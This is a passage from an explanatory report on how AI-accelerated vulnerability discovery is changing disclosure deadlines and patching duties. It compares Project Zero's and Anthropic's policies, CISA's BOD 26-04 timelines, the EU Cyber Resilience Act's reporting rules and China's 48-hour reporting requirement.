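Users don't actually install fixes at a constant rate, and a few never install them, but the table still shows the drawback of Full 30 when vendors do everything right. Attackers who need a good description of the flaw wait ten days for it instead of 30. The choice of rule makes no difference against attackers who can work from the fix, because every machine is exposed to them on day 20 under all four rules.

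Project Zero wants vendors to close this gap and published advice on how to do so a month before the new policy. Silvanovich (2026), in *How to fix a bug in a fix*, divides a repair into sorting the report, writing the fix, testing it, getting approval from partners such as mobile networks, delivering it and, often, restarting the device. In an emergency, testing and delivery usually cause the delays, rather than the early steps or the partners' approval.

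Testing takes time because a bad update can do more harm than the flaw. If an update breaks a phone app, the user can install the next version from the app store, but a phone too broken to receive updates has to be taken in for repair. Vendors therefore send updates to a few users first and watch for trouble, which leaves everyone else exposed for longer. Delivery is slow partly by design, since many devices only check for updates at set intervals, and partly because people put off restarting.

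Vendors can get around this with a feature flag, a switch in the program that they can change from their own servers. In January 2019, Apple turned off group calls in FaceTime this way after users learned that a flaw let callers listen in before anyone answered. A vendor can test both settings well in advance, and changing the switch takes only a tiny message. Several vendors can now switch off some of the code that decodes audio and video and use another decoder instead.

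Meta has gone further by building two versions of its video-calling library into the same program. If a hurried update causes problems, the company can immediately move users back to the older version, so it can test updates less before releasing them. Silvanovich suggests that a vendor could also include two different libraries that do the same job and switch to the other if one has a flaw.

These measures suit large companies that run their own servers and keep control of the software after selling it. In October, PHP's developers could only advise administrators to turn off the affected feature themselves. Silvanovich also presents the methods as a way to deal with small numbers of urgent flaws. They would not help much with the several reports a week, each with a 30-day deadline, that some vendors can expect from Project Zero alone in 2028.

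### Other finders' deadlines

Shepherd (2026) wrote in *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* that vendors and open-source maintainers would soon face a 30-day limit, but for Project Zero's reports that limit was more than 13 months away. Anthropic's 30-day limit for flaws rated high or critical starts a year earlier than Project Zero's, for much the same reason, the growing risk of rediscovery.

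The two organisations disagree about the rest. Anthropic takes severity into account and allows extra time and a delay after the fix, while Project Zero has just abolished the last two. Part of the difference comes from who receives the reports. Project Zero reports a modest number of serious flaws, many of them to large companies, while Anthropic sends thousands of reports of mixed quality, often to volunteers.

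| Finder | Days to fix | Special terms |
|---|---|---|
| Project Zero | 90, then 60 (February 2027), then 30 (January 2028) | No extra time except in rare cases such as hardware; details on the same date even after an early fix |
| Anthropic, reports from 1 January 2027 | 30 for high and critical flaws, 45 for others | 14 more days if the maintainer is making progress; full details 30 days after a fix |
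| CERT/CC | 45 | Exceptions for active attacks and unusually hard repairs |
| Zero Day Initiative | 120 | 30 to 90 if an earlier fix was faulty, depending on severity |

From 2028, Project Zero will hold some of the largest vendors to a deadline shorter than 45 days, which will test CERT/CC's view that nothing shorter is realistic. The Linux kernel's maintainers have gone further and treat flaws found with AI as public from the start.

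When two finders with different rules report the same flaw, the vendor has to meet the shorter deadline. If Project Zero and Anthropic both reported a critical flaw on 1 March 2027, Anthropic's deadline would fall on 31 March and Project Zero's on 30 April. Once Anthropic had published the details, an exception in Project Zero's rules would let Project Zero publish too.

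## Deadlines and duties set by governments

Project Zero and Anthropic can press a vendor to fix a flaw faster only by threatening to publish it. Governments can issue orders, and so far they have directed them at different groups. The United States sets deadlines for its own agencies to install fixes. The European Union requires manufacturers to report attacks, and China requires vendors to report flaws to the government whether or not attackers are using them.

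### Three days for American agencies

CISA can issue binding operational directives, which civilian federal agencies must follow. Its *BOD 22-01*, from November 2021, created the list of exploited flaws that several of the time-to-exploit series are based on. Agencies had two weeks to fix a listed flaw, or six months if its CVE number dated from before 2021. CISA gave no waivers, and an agency that could not install a fix in time had to take the affected machine off its network.

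The list was meant to make agencies first repair the flaws that attackers had already used, which were fewer than 4% of known flaws. Because a flaw was listed only after evidence of an attack, somebody had already been a victim before any agency had to act. By CISA's figures, attackers had used half of the exploited flaws within two days of publication.

On 10 June 2026 CISA issued BOD 26-04, which builds on the older directive. CISA (2026) gave as one reason that AI may further narrow the time between the release of a fix and its exploitation. The new directive asks four yes-or-no questions:

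- Is the flaw on CISA's list?
- Can untrusted people reach the machine over a public network?
- Can attackers reliably automate every step, from finding targets to breaking in?
- Does a successful attack give total control of the software, or all the information on the system?

The table condenses the 16 combinations in CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*. "Check" means the agency must also examine the machine for signs of a break-in.

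| On the list? | Exposed? | Not automatable, partial control | Not automatable, total control | Automatable, partial control | Automatable, total control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Next major upgrade | Next major upgrade | 60 days | 60 days |
| No | Yes | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days |
| Yes | No | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days and check |
| Yes | Yes | 14 days | 3 days and check | 3 days | 3 days and check |

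The three-day limit applies when at least three of the answers are yes, as CISA's Chris Butera explained in AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies*. One of the five combinations that meet this test requires no evidence of an attack, which is the biggest change from the 2021 directive.

The PaperCut campaign shows how that combination could help. An agency that patched an exposed PaperCut server within three days of the first fix on 27 August would have finished by 30 August, a day before the AI-assisted attacker broke into the first server. Two weeks from CISA's listing on 31 August would have ended on 14 September, 12 days after the campaign's recorded break-ins. However, the first PaperCut fixes may not have been enough by themselves, and three days would have been far too slow for wp2shell, where attacks began in 90 minutes.

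An agency can also extend its deadline by reducing a machine's exposure. If it takes a server off the internet, the deadline for an unlisted flaw that is automatable and gives total control goes from three days to 60. Disconnection is therefore a legitimate response when there is no fix, which may be the case when a finder's disclosure deadline runs out. But runZero, which sells tools for finding an organisation's machines, notes that people still disagree about what counts as "publicly exposed".

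The check for intruders is needed because a fix does not remove attackers who are already inside, as the cPanel attacks showed. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, by lawyers at Covington, summarises CISA's recommended timetable. Within two hours of CISA listing a flaw, staff should work out whether they need to check for intruders. They should save evidence and install the fix within a day of the listing, and finish a report within three days of it.

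### Whether agencies can keep up

Agencies must meet the new deadlines from 7 December 2026, 180 days after CISA issued them, so there is no record of compliance yet. There is only a limited record under the old directive. Agencies had to report their progress but faced no penalty for missing a deadline, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*.

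Figures for other organisations are discouraging. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* cites Verizon's finding that organisations fully repaired 26% of the flaws on CISA's list in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time for a full repair rose to 43 days, 40 days longer than the strictest deadline allows. Findings on critical infrastructure were slightly more encouraging. SecurityBrief US reported on a CISA review which found that operators were repairing listed flaws faster than before but still missing the recommended dates.

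CISA expects agencies to find the time by putting off less urgent work. At one large agency it studied, only 1% of flaws fell under the three-day limit and 60% could wait for the next upgrade. Butera said that CISA had chosen three days over 24 hours because agencies could meet the three-day limit. Tod Beardsley of runZero, who used to run CISA's list, was "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies could, and expected three-day deadlines to be frequent. The 1% share at one agency is also weak evidence for a month like October 2026, when there were nearly four times as many new CVE records as in January.

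Agencies also have to judge automation and impact themselves for any flaw that CISA has not rated. Garrity, in *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA’s Accelerated Remediation Timelines*, found that CISA had published ratings for only 45.8% of CVE records. VulnCheck sells such ratings, so it benefits from this gap. The gap matters most for unlisted flaws, where the rating alone determines whether the deadline is three days or 14.

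CISA was already setting short deadlines before the new rules. It could shorten the two-week limit in grave cases, and runZero counted 31 listed flaws with three-day deadlines by June. *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported one such order on 27 October. The deadline fell eight days after PHP released its fix, and it was still unclear how many attacks had succeeded.

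These rules concern installing fixes. The directive does not speed up vendors' repairs or change embargoes. It applies only to civilian agencies, although it directs them to review their contracts, as the law firm Wiley notes in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026). FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for government use, will require suppliers to follow matching rules from the same date.

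### Europe's 24-hour report

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software sold in its market. Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns of attacks on a flaw in its product has had to report them. European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page sets out the steps:

| Report | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after the manufacturer learns of the attack |
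| Full notification | 72 hours after it learns of the attack |
| Final report | 14 days after a fix or other corrective measure is available |

Reporting a severe security incident involves the same first two steps, with a final report due within a month. The manufacturer reports once, through a platform run by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. The report goes to ENISA and a national response team at the same time, according to Sorena's *EU Cyber Resilience Act FAQ Reporting Obligations*.

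*CRA reporting obligations*, by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, explains that the time limit for reporting starts when a manufacturer learns of an attack, even from a customer's complaint or a news story, and that the duty continues after the manufacturer has stopped supporting the product. However, manufacturers don't have to search their old products for attacks.

It is less clear when the duty starts for open-source stewards, the organisations that support free software without selling it. TechTarget lists them among those reporting from September, but ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* says they will use the platform "once applicable". ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) limits their duty to products they help to develop. Many manufacturers may not know about the duty, as Greenbone's *The September 2026 CRA Deadline* (2026) cites a survey in which 66% of software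 producers were unfamiliar with the Act.

In October 2023, while the law was still a draft, dozens of security experts objected in an open letter that governments would build up a store of information about unfixed flaws, which spies and criminals would want to steal and the governments themselves might be tempted to use. The theft of the NSA's tools before WannaCry shows that the fear of theft is reasonable.

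The final Act has several safeguards. The early warning requires little technical detail. A national team normally passes reports to its counterparts in other countries where the product is on sale, but it can delay this on security grounds. In exceptional cases, ENISA at first receives only general information. The narrow trigger for reporting probably protects users more than any of these rules, because a flaw enters the store only when somebody is already attacking it. Very few flaws are ever attacked, whereas Anthropic alone knows of thousands without a fix.

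The reports give governments some information that vendors could otherwise keep secret, but they do not make it public. They could help get fixes installed if national teams use them to warn people quickly. A separate part of the Act requires manufacturers to fix flaws "without delay" from 11 December 2027, but sets no deadline in days.

### A certificate that may go out of date

From the same date, a product must reach the market without known exploitable flaws. Compliance is assessed as the product stands when it reaches the market, and again only if the manufacturer substantially changes it. Mayoral-Vilches argues that this cannot work when an AI agent may find a new flaw the following week, making a certified product unsafe even though it hasn't changed.

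The paper identifies four assumptions behind the Act: finding flaws takes scarce human skill, a product's exploitable flaws can be known when it goes on sale, attacks are rare enough to notice, and repairs keep pace with discoveries. Mayoral-Vilches thinks the Act can survive if the first assumption fails, because it lets manufacturers deal with the most dangerous flaws before the others. If the other three fail, the certificate would be undermined. Constant automated probing would also make it less clear when a flaw must be reported, because the reporting duty depends on reliable evidence that someone has exploited it. For example, sensors recorded the PHP attempts of 17 October, but nobody could say whether they would have worked on real systems.

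Mayoral-Vilches proposes that AI agents test and defend products continuously, and that regulators reassess products when attackers' abilities change. In the paper's main test, an AI attacker achieved 79% of its objectives against an undefended humanoid robot and 14% against one with the firm's defence system. The figures for a robotic lawn mower were 75% and 8%. But the defence system included a firewall and other conventional protections, so the test doesn't show how much the AI agent contributed. A certified product, unlike the undefended ones in the test, would presumably have some defences.

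The paper also cites 23 contests between AI attackers and defenders. Defenders repaired 54.3% of the flaws, while attackers got in through 28.3%. The defenders' lead was not statistically significant when they also had to keep the system running and stop every intrusion, as a real owner would want.

The objection to a one-time assessment is valid for the assessment itself but weaker against the Act as a whole, because manufacturers must also handle new flaws and supply updates throughout the support period. A certificate showing only that a manufacturer repairs flaws quickly would stay useful after the next flaw was discovered, provided the manufacturer continued to repair them quickly.

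### China's 48 hours

China's rules on flaws in network products took effect on 1 September 2021. A vendor that learns of a flaw in its product must report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours, even if no fix exists and no one has exploited it.

The rules also bar researchers from publishing a flaw before the vendor has a remedy, unless they first assess it with the vendor and report it to the authorities. Researchers may not publish tools built to exploit flaws, or share unpublished flaws with anyone abroad except the product's maker. A Chinese researcher could therefore tell a foreign vendor about a flaw but apparently not an outside coordinator such as CERT/CC.

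In a hypothetical example of how the three systems differ, a vendor learns of a flaw on 1 March and of an attack exploiting it on 10 March, then releases a fix on 20 March. CISA lists the flaw the next day with a three-day deadline.

| Date | What the rules require |
|---|---|
| 3 March | China: vendor reports the flaw |
| 11 March | EU: manufacturer sends an early warning |
| 13 March | EU: manufacturer sends a full notification |
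| 24 March | United States: agencies finish installing the fix |
| 3 April | EU: manufacturer sends a final report |

In this example, the Chinese state knows of the flaw for 17 days before users can repair it, and no attacks are known during the first week. The European letter warned about this kind of store of unrepaired flaws, but the Chinese rule lacks the European rule's narrow trigger. In *Sleight of Hand* (2023), a report for the Atlantic Council think tank, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso traced how reports to the ministry reach other bodies, including some with ties to the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service.

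It is harder to establish whether the state uses these flaws in attacks. No one has publicly traced a flaw from a vendor's mandatory report to an attack. In its 2022 *Digital Defense Report*, Microsoft judged that the rules were probably the reason China-based groups used more zero-days in the rules' first year, but it inferred this from the timing. Google's count of zero-days linked to Chinese espionage doubled between 2024 and 2025 with no change in the rules to explain it, so a rise over a single year is weak evidence of their effect.

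The evidence that the state enforces the rules is better. An employee of Alibaba's cloud business reported Log4Shell to the software's maintainers in November 2021. The next month, Chinese media reported that the ministry had suspended its threat-sharing partnership with the company for six months because Alibaba had not promptly told the ministry about the flaw.

China's rules keep software flaws secret from the public for longer while requiring their disclosure to the state. They also require vendors to repair flaws promptly, but the ban on early publication means that private finders can no longer press vendors for a repair by threatening to publish.

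### Calls for a national repair effort

None of these measures makes anyone responsible for repairing many flaws at once. Melissa Hathaway, who led cybersecurity policy work under two American presidents, proposes something closer to this in *Responsible Disclosure in the Age of AI*. Schneier (2026) drew attention to the article on 1 June in *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI*. Hathaway argues that AI is exposing decades of mistakes by an industry that put quick release ahead of safe design. She wants governments, vendors, infrastructure operators and emergency services to coordinate large-scale updates, and calls for sustained investment in automatic repair.

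WannaCry supports the case for coordination, because NHS Digital could not make hospitals install the fix. A national body with CISA's powers over agencies, and the staff to help small organisations, might have done better. It would still have needed a plan for old scanners whose manufacturers had to supply the update. Hathaway also names unsupported systems as a growing risk.

Two readers of Schneier's blog raised useful objections. Clive Robinson expected a large but temporary clean-up of familiar kinds of mistakes, and thought the article included little on how to do the work or prevent new mistakes. Another reader asked where the article's window of 12 to 24 months for fixing flaws came from, and suggested that it described how long openly available models would take to catch up. If so, the window was too long, since GLM 5.3 came close to Claude Mythos Preview only two months after Schneier's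 post.

Coordination also makes secrecy harder to keep, because the people who prepare updates in advance have to know about the flaws. One distributor's early release broke the PHP2Shell embargo. A national programme would have to share many more fixes with many more recipients, some of them abroad. It could avoid most of that risk by starting with fixes that vendors have already released and that only need installing. An international programme that also handled unreleased fixes would have to decide whether to include Chinese vendors, who could not promise to keep a flaw in their own products from their government for more than 48 hours.
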